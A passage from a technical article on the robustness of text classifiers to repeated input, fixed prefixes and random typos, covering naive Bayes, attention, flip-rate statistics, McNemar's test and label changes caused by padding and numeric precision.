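# Robustness of text classifiers to repeated input, added prefixes and random typos

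## Text classifiers and the three changes to their input

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed set. Spam filters use the labels "spam" and "not spam". Other classifiers sort news stories by topic, or film reviews into positive and negative, a task called sentiment analysis.

A classifier is robust to a change in its input if it performs about as well after the change as before. Researchers call a rule for changing the text a perturbation. Three of the simplest are writing the text twice, putting the same phrase in front of every text, and adding random typos. These changes wouldn't normally affect how a person classifies a film review, but they all change the numbers inside a classifier and sometimes the label it outputs.

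### From words to a label

The textbook chapter *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through a four-word film review, "predictable with no fun".

A classifier splits the text into units called tokens, which in the simplest systems are whole words. It turns the tokens into numbers, combines them, computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. The margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest scores.

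The simplest way to combine words is to count them. A bag-of-words classifier keeps the number of times each word occurs and throws away the order. Naive Bayes, a method of this kind that dates from 1961, estimates from labelled training texts how common each word is under each label. The score for label c is then

log P(c) + Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | c),

where P(c) is the share of training texts with that label and the sum runs over the words wᵢ of the review. Each word adds its own fixed amount to the score, which makes naive Bayes a linear classifier.

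Jurafsky and Martin train theirs on three negative reviews and two positive ones. The word "with" occurs in none of the five, so the classifier ignores it. The method also adds one to every word count, so that a word missing from one class does not drive that class's probability to zero. Taking logarithms of their figures shows what each part contributes to the lead of "negative" over "positive":

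| Evidence | Under "negative" | Under "positive" | Added to the lead of "negative" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of training reviews | 3/5 | 2/5 | +0.41 |
| "predictable" | 2/34 | 1/29 | +0.53 |
| "no" | 2/34 | 1/29 | +0.53 |
| "fun" | 1/34 | 2/29 | −0.85 |
| Total | | | +0.62 |

The classifier labels the review correctly, with a margin of 0.62, which makes "negative" a little under twice as probable as "positive". But "fun" counts as evidence for "positive", because a bag of words doesn't record that "no" came just before it. An old remedy is to mark every word that follows a negation, so that "fun" becomes a separate item, "NOT_fun", with its own count. A common variant, binary naive Bayes, counts each word at most once per text, because whether a word occurs seems to matter more for sentiment than how often it occurs.

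### Encoders, decoders and attention

Most newer classifiers are transformers, neural networks that keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and update it at each layer using information from other tokens. Their tokens are often pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare or misspelt word is split into several.

The step that mixes tokens is attention. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, first present it in a simplified form as a weighted sum,

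aᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the current vector of token j and αᵢⱼ is the weight that token j gets in the new vector for token i. To find the weights, the model scores how similar token i is to each token j, then applies a softmax, a function that exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. The weights are therefore positive and sum to one, so the result is a weighted average. In the full version, learned matrices first turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query of token i with the key of token j, and it averages the values. Several such "heads" run side by side in each layer (eight in the original transformer).

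Because the weights sum to one, adding a token that token i can attend to reduces the weight on the tokens already there.

In an encoder transformer, such as the widely used BERT, every token can draw on every other. In a decoder transformer, the type behind most large language models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. If each word of the example is one token, an encoder can mix "fun" into the vector for "no" and "no" into the vector for "fun". A decoder can mix "no" into the vector for "fun" but not the reverse, and because "predictable" comes first, it can draw only on itself.

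An average doesn't depend on order, so transformers also need a position encoding, which is information about each token's position. Some models use absolute positions and add a different vector for each one. Others use relative positions and adjust the attention score between two tokens based on the distance between them. Adding five tokens to the front of a review would shift the absolute position of every word in it by five but leave the distances between its words unchanged.

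### Fine-tuned and prompted classifiers

There are two usual ways to get labels from a transformer. The first is to use a fine-tuned classifier, which is a pretrained model trained further on labelled examples of one task. The standard recipe for encoders, as described in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026), is to take the final vector of a special marker token that represents the whole text, add a linear layer that turns this vector into one score per label, and train the whole network. Some classifiers use the average of all the token vectors instead. In both cases the last step is linear, as in naive Bayes, but it uses features the network has learned instead of word counts.

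A prompted classifier is a large language model that is given an instruction, such as "Is this film review positive or negative?", followed by the review, with no further training. The prompt may include a few solved examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot). The model replies in text, which may not contain a permitted label. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026), which compared methods of extracting labels on eleven open models and five datasets, counted such replies as errors. A perturbation can therefore lower a prompted classifier's accuracy by spoiling the format of its answer, which cannot happen to a fine-tuned classifier.

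The alternative is to restrict the output to the permitted labels and read the probability of each. A label can run to several tokens, and "very positive" and "very negative" start with the same one, so the model has to score the whole label. Cook and Song found that the extraction method rarely affected accuracy significantly, though replacing the labels with single letters lowered it by 3 to 6 points on average. The method had a large effect on how well the classifier's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, scores based on token probabilities reached 0.74 to 0.77, while asking the model to state its confidence, or sampling several answers and counting how often each appeared, gave 0.57 to 0.66. Many commercial services return only the text, as Valdes Gonzalez notes. An experimenter using one of these can see whether the label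 changed but can't measure the margin between label probabilities.

Neither kind of classifier has displaced the other. Valdes Gonzalez found that the two performed similarly on film reviews. On the long reviews of the IMDB dataset, the best fine-tuned encoder had a macro F1 (an average over labels, with a maximum of 100) of 94.8, and the best prompted model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 96.5. On SST-2, a set of much shorter review excerpts, BERT and few-shot Claude tied at 94.4, and GPT-4o without examples scored 87.0. Those language models are well behind the current ones, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option it is offered, on 46 test sets from published papers. With only a prompt, Jev matched or beat the paper's own method on 12 of the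 46, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had been trained on the paper's own labelled data. When Jev fell short, the most common reason they found was a labelling convention that isn't clear from the label's name. In one hate-speech dataset, for instance, "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that praise hate groups.

### The three perturbations defined

Write x for the text to be classified and T(x) for the text after the perturbation.

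- **Repetition:** T(x) = xx, the text followed by a second copy of itself, usually with a space or a line break between.
- **Fixed prefix:** T(x) = px, where p is a phrase and is the same for every item in the test set.
- **Random typos:** T(x) is x after a process that goes through it and alters each character, or each word, with a fixed probability ε.

| Perturbation | The review afterwards |
| --- | --- |
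| None | predictable with no fun |
| Repetition | predictable with no fun predictable with no fun |
| Fixed prefix, p = "Here is a film review:" | Here is a film review: predictable with no fun |
| Random typos | predicatble wth no fun |

Repetition and the fixed prefix always produce the same altered text from a given input. Typos differ on each run, so an experimenter has to average over several runs or use one altered copy throughout. For a prompted classifier, the experimenter also has to choose whether x is the review alone or the entire prompt, including the instruction.

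The typo definition leaves several choices open. If each of the review's 20 letters has a 5% chance of being altered, one letter changes on average, but about 36% of the time none does and the "perturbed" review is identical to the original. Longer words are also more likely to change, with a 43% chance for "predictable" and 10% for "no". If the process picks words instead of letters, the two are equally likely to change. Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions*, set the number of altered words instead, at up to eight per text. Eight words are nearly half of an average SST-2 review (18 words) and about 3% of an average IMDB review (233 words).

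Studies also differ in the kinds of typo they introduce. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) uses four operations that are typical of the field: swapping two neighbouring letters inside a word, dropping an inside letter, inserting a random letter, and replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. The first two leave the ends of words unchanged, so they can never alter "no", the one word that determines how to read "fun". Desai and colleagues include doubled letters and sound-alikes such as "their" for "there". Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a catalogue of 68 text perturbations from IBM Research, warns that "typos" may refer to different edits in different studies. Accuracy losses from typos are comparable only if the rate, the unit and the operations match.

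Typos also change the number of tokens in the input, even if the number of letters stays the same. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) points out that they can change how a model splits and represents familiar words. For example, a reader sees "predicatble" as a single misspelled word, but a transformer may receive three or four fragments, none of them closely associated with dull films during training.

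### When the right label stays the same

A perturbation is label-preserving if a competent human would give the same label before and after it. If it isn't label-preserving, we learn little from a changed prediction, or flip, because the classifier may have been right both times.

*Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues, 2022) defines this formally. An invariant transformation turns a text and its label (x, y) into (x′, y), changing the text but keeping the label. A "sibylvariant" one turns them into (x′, y′), also changing the label in a way the experimenter knows beforehand. Replacing "love" with "hate" in "I love pizza" is sibylvariant if the task is sentiment classification. The paper's main point is that a transformation's class depends on the task. For example, inserting random words doesn't change a text's topic but can make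 a grammatical sentence ungrammatical.

Whether each of the three changes preserves the correct label depends on the task. Repeating a text does not affect its sentiment or topic, but it matters in spam filtering and in detecting machine-written text, where repetition is itself a reason for suspicion. Typos usually leave a review as negative as it was, but they change what is being judged if the task is to assess grammar or spelling. Even in sentiment analysis, a typo can produce another real word and alter the meaning, as when "predictable with no fun" becomes "predictable with no gun". Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore mark most typos as invariant for topic but only probably invariant for sentiment.

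Prefixes need the most care because their effect on the correct label depends on the wording and the task. Adding "Here is a film review:" does not change the label. Adding "It is false that this film was" turns the example into praise, or at least into a denial that the film was bad, but it should not affect a classifier that separates film reviews from restaurant reviews. Harel-Canada and colleagues likewise treat added positive or negative phrases as changing the label for sentiment but not for topic.

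More surprisingly, they list adding or removing a negation as probably invariant for sentiment. That is defensible for a 200-word review, where one "not" seldom determines the sentiment, but not for the four-word review "predictable with no fun", which becomes "predictable with fun" when the "no" is removed. So whether a perturbation preserves the label depends on the individual text, including its length, as well as the task.

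Researchers mostly assume that these changes preserve the meaning of the text. Tran tested this by having a language model judge whether the text meant the same before and after a change. Adding blank space or quotation marks at the two ends preserved the meaning every time. Word-level edits preserved it 74% of the time, and adding an emotional or role-playing preamble scored low. These figures come from only six test inputs, and the word-level edits include dropped words and synonym replacements as well as typos, so 74% is not a rate for typos alone. Still, the low score for preambles suggests that adding a prefix can change the meaning of the text.

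### Perturbed test sets as an artificial distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. When a sentiment classifier trained on newspaper reviews is run on social media posts, several things change at once: the vocabulary and topics are new, the texts are shorter and contain more slang, and the share of negative opinions may be different.

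A stress test creates a small, deliberate shift by applying one perturbation to every item of an ordinary test set. The method became well known in 2018 through test sets for inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. It is attractive because the experimenter knows exactly what changed and can reuse the old labels. Desai and colleagues argued for altered test sets on the grounds that classifiers do badly on real users' writing, that representative samples of that writing are hard to collect, and that typos and noise can stand in for it.

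The three changes vary a lot in how well they stand in for real changes in input. People do make typos, and Desai and colleagues put their share at 1.8% in the unaltered SST-2 test set and 2.9% in IMDB, so a typo test increases something already present in the data. Hardly anyone writes a whole review twice, and no natural source of data puts the same phrase in front of every item. Harel-Canada and colleagues caution that tests outside the expected range of inputs are unlikely to be fair or useful. A failure on doubled text does show something about the classifier, but connecting it with failures on text from a new website or a new year takes further evidence.

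### Random changes and searched-for changes

For the perturbations described so far, the experimenter fixes the rule in advance, without using the classifier's output, and applies it to every text. The average drop in performance measures average-case robustness. An adversarial attack tests worst-case robustness by trying many small edits to the same text, checking the classifier's output and keeping whichever edit causes a mistake.

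Average-case and worst-case error can differ greatly. There are 500 ways to replace one letter of "predictable with no fun" with another letter (20 positions, 25 alternatives each). Suppose exactly one of them makes the classifier label the review "positive". A random replacement has a 1 in 500 chance of being that one, so the average-case error on this review is 0.2%. The worst-case error is 100%, because a single replacement that changes the label is enough for the review to count as a failure.

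Desai and colleagues deleted the words a classifier relied on most, instead of random ones. They identified these words with LIME, a tool that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction, but did not check whether each deletion had worked. On SST-2, the accuracy of a recurrent neural network, an older design than the transformer, fell from 89.5% to 84.7% when one random word was deleted and to 77.0% when one important word was deleted. The accuracy of FastText, a simpler model built on word vectors, fell from 86.7% to 85.3% and 84.8% respectively. Deleting an important word instead of a random one therefore lowered accuracy by a further 7.7 percentage points for the recurrent network but only 0.5 for FastText, a difference that random deletion alone would not have revealed.

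A worst-case figure is also only as reliable as the search that produced it. Harel-Canada and colleagues ran three attack programs against BERT classifiers trained on ten examples per label. On IMDB, TextFooler, which substitutes similar words, succeeded 86% of the time, while DeepWordBug, which misspells words, succeeded 25% of the time. Testing with DeepWordBug alone would have made the classifier look fairly robust.

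An advantage of average-case tests is that every classifier gets the same texts. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* keeps its misspelt files fixed for this reason, and contrasts them with an attack that is optimised for each model. With repetition, only the number of copies can be optimised. Typos and prefixes can be average-case tests or optimised attacks, depending on how the experimenter chose them. For example, a prefix is an average-case test if it was written down before the experiment, but not if it was picked as the most damaging of ten thousand candidates.

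## Measuring accuracy loss and label changes

A stress test produces two predictions for each item, one on the original text and one on the perturbed text. Most studies summarise these as a change in accuracy, which compares the number of correct predictions on each version but doesn't show which predictions changed.

### What accuracy leaves out

Suppose a classifier gets 900 items right on a two-label test set of 1,000. After the perturbation, it gets 40 of those 900 wrong but gets 25 of its 100 earlier mistakes right.

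| | Right after | Wrong after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right before | 860 | 40 |
| Wrong before | 25 | 75 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%, a loss of 1.5 points. But 65 labels have flipped, so the flip rate is 6.5%.

In general, let L be the number of items that go from right to wrong, G the number that go from wrong to right, and n the size of the test set. Items that are right both times or wrong both times add nothing to the difference between the two totals, so

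change in accuracy = (G − L) / n.

With two labels, every flip turns a right answer wrong or a wrong one right, so

flip rate = (G + L) / n.

Accuracy can never change by more than the flip rate, because the difference between two counts can't be larger than their sum. The change equals the flip rate only if every flip goes the same way.

The accuracies also set an upper limit on the flip rate. When two predictions differ, at least one is wrong, so the flip rate is at most the sum of the two error rates. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves this for two separately trained models, whose rate of disagreement researchers call churn. Here the limit is 10% + 11.5% = 21.5%, so the two accuracies only narrow the flip rate to between 1.5% and 21.5%.

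In practice, label changes often cancel out and leave accuracy the same. In *TIVS*, Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) shuffled the image tokens given to a vision-language model answering yes/no questions. Its accuracy on 64 questions was 78.1% both before and after shuffling, but four answers changed, two from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. Similarly, Tran reports that swapping easily confused words in multiple-choice questions changed around fifty answers on each model but left accuracy almost unchanged.

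With more than two labels, an item can also go from one wrong label to another. Suppose the labels are news topics, and 20 of the 75 items that are wrong both times get a different wrong topic after the perturbation. Accuracy is still 88.5%, but the flip rate rises to 8.5%. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) graded answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and compared each model's grade on a question with its most common grade across paraphrases. One small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, had an accuracy of 16.9% by either grade on a set of factual questions, but the two grades differed on 23.1% of them. Some of those changes were between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which don't affect accuracy.

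Some published flip rates leave out changes from one wrong label to another. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which helped make flips a standard measure for compressed language models, counts only right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes, partly because users of multiple-choice tests may care less about the rest. By that definition, the news classifier's flip rate is 6.5% rather than 8.5%. Leaving out the other changes is harder to justify for a classifier that routes messages to departments, because they send a message to a different wrong department.

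A single flip rate also combines wrong labels that become correct with correct labels that become wrong. Huang and Zhang (2026) make this point in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* about models that change their answers when a user objects. Reporting the two counts separately adds one line of output.

### Testing the accuracy change

The usual way to check whether a loss of 1.5 points could be chance is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. It uses only the items whose correctness changed. If the perturbation were as likely to repair an answer as to break one, each of these L + G items would be a coin toss, and L − G would have a mean of zero and a variance of L + G. The statistic is the squared difference divided by that variance:

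χ² = (L − G)² / (L + G) = (40 − 25)² / 65 = 225 / 65 ≈ 3.46.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so this result falls just short of the usual threshold. Some studies, including *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025), subtract one from the difference before squaring because counts are whole numbers. That gives 196/65, or about 3.02.

The same loss of accuracy is stronger evidence when fewer flips come with it. Had the classifier lost 15 items and gained none, the statistic would be 225/15 = 15, far above the threshold. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that the chance of detecting a real difference depends on the size of the difference, the size of the test set and how often the two sets of predictions agree. With the original percentages on 2,000 items, the statistic would double to 6.92.

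The chi-squared approximation is poor when few items change. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which compares detectors of machine-written reviews, switches to exact coin-toss probabilities below 25 changed items. Five losses and no gains have a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, so the fewest changes that can be significant at the 5% level is six, all in the same direction.

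McNemar's test does not measure label stability. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 inputs correctly, a perturbation that makes 100 of those labels wrong and corrects all 100 wrong ones would change 20% of the labels but give a test statistic of zero.

It can also miss a systematic push towards one label. Suppose all 65 flips in the first example went from "positive" to "negative", so that the classifier now gets 40 positive reviews wrong and 25 negative ones right. If we count label changes instead of changes in correctness, the same formula gives 65²/65 = 65, which clearly shows the push. For three or more labels, the Stuart-Maxwell test can detect such a push, as *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) explains in a study of hate-speech detection. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) likewise separates flips by direction, testing whether noisy text changes language models' judgments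 of a passage from "neutral" to "biased" more often than the reverse.

### Changes in probability and the margin condition

A perturbation can move a classifier's probabilities without changing any label. Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved between labels:

TV = ½ Σₖ |p′ₖ − pₖ|,

where pₖ and p′ₖ are the probabilities of label k before and after. The factor of one half is there because probability that leaves one label arrives at another, and the sum counts it twice. If three labels have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 before and 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12 after, the distance is ½ (0.12 + 0.10 + 0.02) = 0.12. The label stays the same, but its lead has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.08.

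A classifier's calibration can get much worse even when few of its decisions change, which matters to anyone who uses its probabilities. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) removed six layers from Laya, an encoder that picks among named options. On data like its training data, only 0.9% of its decisions changed, but its calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 5.9% to 39.2%.

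A label can flip only if some score moves by at least half the margin. Call the margin g, and suppose the perturbation moves no score by more than ε. At worst, the winning label drops by ε and a rival rises by ε, which shrinks the lead by 2ε, so the winner still leads if g is greater than 2ε. The same argument works for probabilities. No label's probability can change by more than TV, so the label can't flip if the lead in probability is greater than 2 × TV. In the three-label example, the lead was 0.30 and 2 × TV was 0.24, so a flip was impossible.

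When the condition holds, the label cannot change. The label can also stay the same when the condition fails, because the margin changes only by the difference between the two scores' changes. For example, the naive Bayes classifier labelled "predictable with no fun" as negative by a margin of 0.62. If a typo turns "no" into "bo", which was not in its training data, the classifier ignores the word. The score for "negative" then rises by 2.83 and the score for "positive" by 3.37. Both changes are many times half the margin, so the condition fails. But most of the increase is common to both scores, so the margin shrinks by only 0.53, to 0.09, and the label stays negative.

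*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves a version of the condition for image classifiers and cautions against one way of testing it. If an experimenter measures how far each item's scores moved and then checks that the items with wide margins kept their labels, arithmetic guarantees that the check will pass. Predicting label changes requires a separate estimate of the movement.

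The number of flips therefore depends heavily on how many items have margins near zero, a point that *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes about compression. For example, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) ran a small language model on the same sequences one at a time and then 32 at a time. Of 32,640 next-token choices, 62 changed, all among the 4.3% where the leading token was ahead by less than 0.05.

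### Labels that change when the text does not

That last experiment used unaltered text. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The number of texts processed together affects that order.

The most thorough measurement of such effects in text classifiers is *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026), which came from Amazon in October. The researchers trained 180 classifiers from scratch, one for each combination of four designs, three sizes, five datasets and three random seeds. The datasets were SST-2, its five-label version SST-5, IMDB, AG News (topics) and Emotion. Two designs used BERT. The other two used GPT-2, a decoder, one to predict a label after reading the text and the other to compute how probable the whole text is under each label. The researchers then held the trained model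 and the text fixed and varied the serving conditions, which are the settings under which the software runs the model.

The analysis includes only the 158 classifiers whose accuracy beat random guessing by at least 15% in relative terms, because a classifier that gives every text the same label would look perfectly stable. Repeating a run under identical conditions gave bit-for-bit identical scores, so the changes below come from the settings.

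| Setting changed | Mean flip rate | Highest in any one comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Padded length | 10.3% | 67.1% |
| Number format | 1.6% | 40.4% |
| Move from a full-precision GPU to an 8-bit CPU | 1.5% | 38.6% |
| Number of texts processed together | 0.02% | 5.2% |

Padding had by far the largest effect. Software usually processes texts in batches and adds padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. The model's attention skips the padding, but in the GPT-2 classifiers padding still shifted the positions of the words, because it was on the left and each token's position came from its column in the batch. A text of L tokens padded to width T occupies positions T − L to T − 1, so a four-token review gets positions 4 to 7 at width 8 and 124 to 127 at width 128. GPT-2 uses learned absolute positions, so it receives different input for the same words. An added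 prefix can shift positions in the same way.

Padding changed labels only in the GPT-2 classifiers, where 20.1% flipped. None of 176,778 labels changed in the BERT classifiers, which had padding on the right. The mean of 10.3% therefore combines badly affected designs with unaffected ones and isn't a rate to expect from a typical classifier. The rate was 40.0% in public pretrained GPT-2 models that the researchers fine-tuned. Left padding alone doesn't explain the flips, because Qwen3, a newer model with left padding and relative positions, changed none of 29,463 labels.

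The researchers confirmed the explanation by changing how GPT-2 classifiers number tokens. They trained classifiers that number the real tokens from zero, wherever those tokens sit in the batch, and changing the padded length then flipped none of 25,986 labels. When they made the same classifiers use column-based positions instead, 5,769 labels (22%) flipped.

Padding sometimes changed the label even when the margin was wide. Among predictions where the winning label led by at least 4 in raw score, which makes it about 55 times as probable as the runner-up, padding changed 51 of 46,006 two-label decisions and 312 of 74,745 with more labels. This is consistent with the margin condition, because padding changed the scores by large amounts. Even when the label stayed the same, the largest score change within each prediction averaged 5 in the small models and 21 in the large ones. Changing the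 number format changed no labels among predictions with a margin this wide.

Reduced precision mostly affected the probabilities. At full precision, changing the number of texts in the batch flipped none of 226,104 labels and moved probabilities by less than 0.00001. In bf16, a 16-bit format commonly used for its speed, the same change moved one text's probabilities by as much as 56.7 percentage points. That shift occurred among the predictions with the widest margins, where only 0.18% of labels changed, so monitoring labels alone would have missed it. Rankings are affected more than labels. Switching from full precision to bf16 gave 12.7% of the places in each label's top 1% to different texts.

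With 8-bit integers, the other texts in a batch can change a text's label. Some software sets the rounding step from the values in the whole batch, so one person's text affects how another's is rounded. In batches of 256, swapping the other texts changed 3.7% of labels in the GPT-2 design that scores the whole text.

Kasa and colleagues tested a separate fix for each cause:

- **Padding:** numbering positions by the order of the real tokens removed the flips and, because batches no longer needed a fixed length, roughly doubled the speed.
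- **Batch size:** arithmetic routines that always add in the same order made the scores identical, but took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long on large batches.
- **8-bit rounding:** fixing the grid in advance removed the influence of other texts.
- **Remaining narrow margins:** rerunning the least certain 22% of predictions under reference conditions caught all 44 disagreements in a test on 1,274 texts.

The padding fix has to be in place during training. When it was applied only afterwards, to the fine-tuned public models, it cut the flips to one in 29,463, but five of the fifteen models began giving every text the same label. This would have looked like a success if only the flip rate had been measured.

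The study covers one GPU, one CPU and two phones, and leaves out large language models prompted to choose a label. Its rates are averages over a designed grid of conditions, so they don't estimate how often labels change in everyday use.

### The flip rate of unchanged text

A perturbation's flip rate needs a baseline, which is the flip rate when the classifier runs again on the original text. If 6.5% of labels flip after a perturbation and 5% flip on a rerun, most of the 6.5% may be unrelated to the perturbation.

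The baseline can be zero. Khan and Tiwari found no changes in 2,294 decisions when they reran Laya at full precision with other batch sizes and orders. The baseline is often well above zero for prompted models that sample their output at random. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put long strings of made-up words in front of exam questions and asked each question 20 times with the strings and 20 times without. They measured the absolute change in the share of correct answers for each question and averaged it over all questions. They then resampled the runs without added text to estimate how large this average would be by chance.

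| Model and question set | Change in overall accuracy | Average change per question | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 0.0 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | −2.1 | 6.6 | 5.3 |

The two models have nearly the same raw instability, but noise accounts for about a third of it in the first model and four-fifths in the second. Zhang and colleagues subtract the noise and report the rest, but they caution that the result is not an unbiased estimate of the effect.

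Rerunning the original text unchanged isn't always an adequate baseline. Doubling a text or adding a prefix makes it longer, which can change the padded length, and that change alone can flip labels. The GPT-2 classifiers in the Amazon study would have shown no flips in a rerun under identical conditions. A fairer baseline is the original text run at the same padded length and batch size as the perturbed version.

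### What a sound test includes

A good typo test uses several random draws and reports how much the results vary. Tools such as Tran's accept a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so others can reproduce each draw. Draws on the same review are related, so five draws on 1,000 reviews should not be treated as 5,000 independent items. Qiao and colleagues averaged the draws for each question, then resampled whole images along with all the questions about them. With 192 questions about 32 images, the average accuracy change was −0.17 points, but the 95% interval ran from −3.47 to +3.30, so a loss of three points remains possible.

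A prefix test needs several prefixes because the result for one may depend on its wording. Zhang and colleagues used ten strings of equal length. When they tried other kinds of irrelevant text on GPT-5.4, the affected questions only partly overlapped, with an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro.

Drawing conclusions about a type of classifier, rather than one trained copy, requires training it with several seeds. When Kasa and colleagues applied the padding fix after training, two of the three SST-2 models collapsed to a single label and the third did not, so an experiment with only one model could have led to either conclusion.

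Accuracy on the original and altered inputs should be compared in pairs, item by item, using McNemar's test for a single run or resampling for several. Researchers who single out the worst-affected items should choose them using half of the runs and measure the drop on the other half, because some items will show a large drop only by chance. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, Zhang and colleagues found an average drop of 36.8 points in the worst-affected tenth of questions when they used the same runs for both steps, and 29.0 points when they split the runs.

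Tests of repetition and prefixes also need a control, such as a run of full stops as long as the added text. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which irrelevant filler, and even blank space, made language models perform worse. If the full stops change as many labels as a second copy of the review does, the added length is probably the cause, not the repeated words.

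## Repeating the input to a trained classifier

Writing a text twice adds no information, but many classifiers count the second copy as further evidence. The effect on the label depends on how the classifier combines the tokens. For simpler designs, the exact effect can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

### Word counts

Take a linear classifier with two labels. Its score is a + b, where a is the total contribution of the words and b is the bias, a constant that the classifier adds for every text. A positive score means one label and a negative score the other. Repetition doubles every word count but leaves the bias alone, so

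a + b becomes 2a + b.

The label flips exactly when a and b have opposite signs and

|b|/2 < |a| < |b|.

If |a| is smaller than |b|/2, the bias still outweighs the doubled evidence. If |a| is larger than |b|, the words already outweighed the bias in the original. Doubling the input can therefore only flip the prediction to the label that the words favour. With n copies the score is na + b and the lower limit falls to |b|/n, so enough copies will overcome any bias.

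Naive Bayes has the same form, with the log prior odds as the bias and the log likelihood ratio as the evidence. Suppose a spam filter starts from prior odds of 1:4 (one spam message for every four ordinary ones) and the words of a message are three times as probable in spam as in ordinary mail. The odds of spam are 1/4 × 3 = 0.75, so the filter lets the message through. If the sender pastes the message twice, the filter computes 1/4 × 3 × 3 = 2.25 and labels it spam, because the estimated probability of spam has risen from 43% to 69%.

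The mistake comes from naive Bayes's assumption that words are independent of each other once the label is fixed. A second copy is fully predictable from the first under either label, so its true likelihood ratio is 1, but the filter multiplies by 3 again.

For "predictable with no fun", the prior and the words both favour "negative", so repetition only increases the margin, from 0.62 to 0.84. Repetition changes the label of the two-word review "predictable fun" under the same classifier. The words favour "positive" by 0.32 and the prior favours "negative" by 0.41, so the classifier labels the review "negative" by a margin of 0.09. When the review is written twice, the label becomes "positive" by a margin of 0.23.

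Flips like this should be rarer in long texts, because the total evidence usually grows with length and the prior doesn't. They can't happen in naive Bayes if every label is equally common in the training data, since all the scores then double and keep their order. The probabilities still change, however. With even prior odds, a second copy of the text raises a probability of 90% (odds of 9:1) to 98.8% (81:1), even though the copy adds no new information.

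### Averages and maxima

Dividing each word count by the length of the text removes the problem. If a word occurs k times among N words, it occurs 2k times among 2N when the text is doubled, so the ratio is the same. Averaged word vectors don't change either, for the same reason. Doubling the text also doesn't affect binary naive Bayes, which counts each word at most once, or a network that keeps only the largest value of each feature across the text.

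Repetition affects these designs slightly if they use features that span several words. "Predictable with no fun" contains three pairs of neighbouring words. The doubled version contains each of them twice, plus "fun predictable" where the copies meet. The new pair is one of seven here, but it would be one of 465 in a doubled IMDB review of average length (233 words).

Negation marking can do more damage where the copies meet, because it usually continues to the next punctuation mark. Without a full stop between the copies, the "no" in the first copy also marks the start of the second, and "predictable" becomes "NOT_predictable", which sounds like praise.

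### Why a transformer without positions ignores repetition

Attention is also a weighted average, and in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) proved a matching result for transformers without position encodings. If every symbol makes up the same proportion of two inputs, the transformer gives the same output for both (Proposition 3.1). They call this proportion invariance. Repeating a text doesn't change the proportions, so it can't change the output.

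The proof rests on a cancellation in the softmax. Without position encodings, all tokens of the same type v (all the occurrences of "fun", say) start with the same vector xᵥ. Token i therefore gives each of them the same raw attention score, sᵥ. If type v occurs nᵥ times, we can group the sum by type and write the new vector for token i as

zᵢ = Σᵥ nᵥ exp(sᵥ) xᵥ / Σᵥ nᵥ exp(sᵥ).

Repeating the input doubles every nᵥ. The factor of two cancels between the numerator and denominator, so zᵢ stays the same. The other steps in a layer treat each token separately, so tokens of the same type still share one vector at the start of the next layer, and the same argument applies there. The argument also holds with learned queries, keys and values, because they depend only on the token's vector.

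Pérez and colleagues asked what such a network can compute. It can tell whether a string contains more a's than b's, which depends only on their proportions, but not whether the number of a's is even. For example, "aabb" and "aaabbb" have the same proportions, but only the first has an even number of a's. A sentiment classifier built this way could compare the shares of kind and unkind words in a review, but it couldn't use their order.

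### What breaks the invariance in a real encoder

Encoders such as BERT don't meet the conditions of the proposition, and they depart from it in several ways.

**Position encodings.** With absolute positions, each word is paired with its position in the input. The original review has "fun" at position 4, and the doubled review has it at positions 4 and 8, with a different vector at each. Proportion invariance would hold if the second copy reused positions 1 to 4, but ordinary software numbers it 5 to 8. Relative positions don't restore the invariance either. The first "no" is one position before the first "fun" and five before the second, so the two pairs get different attention scores.

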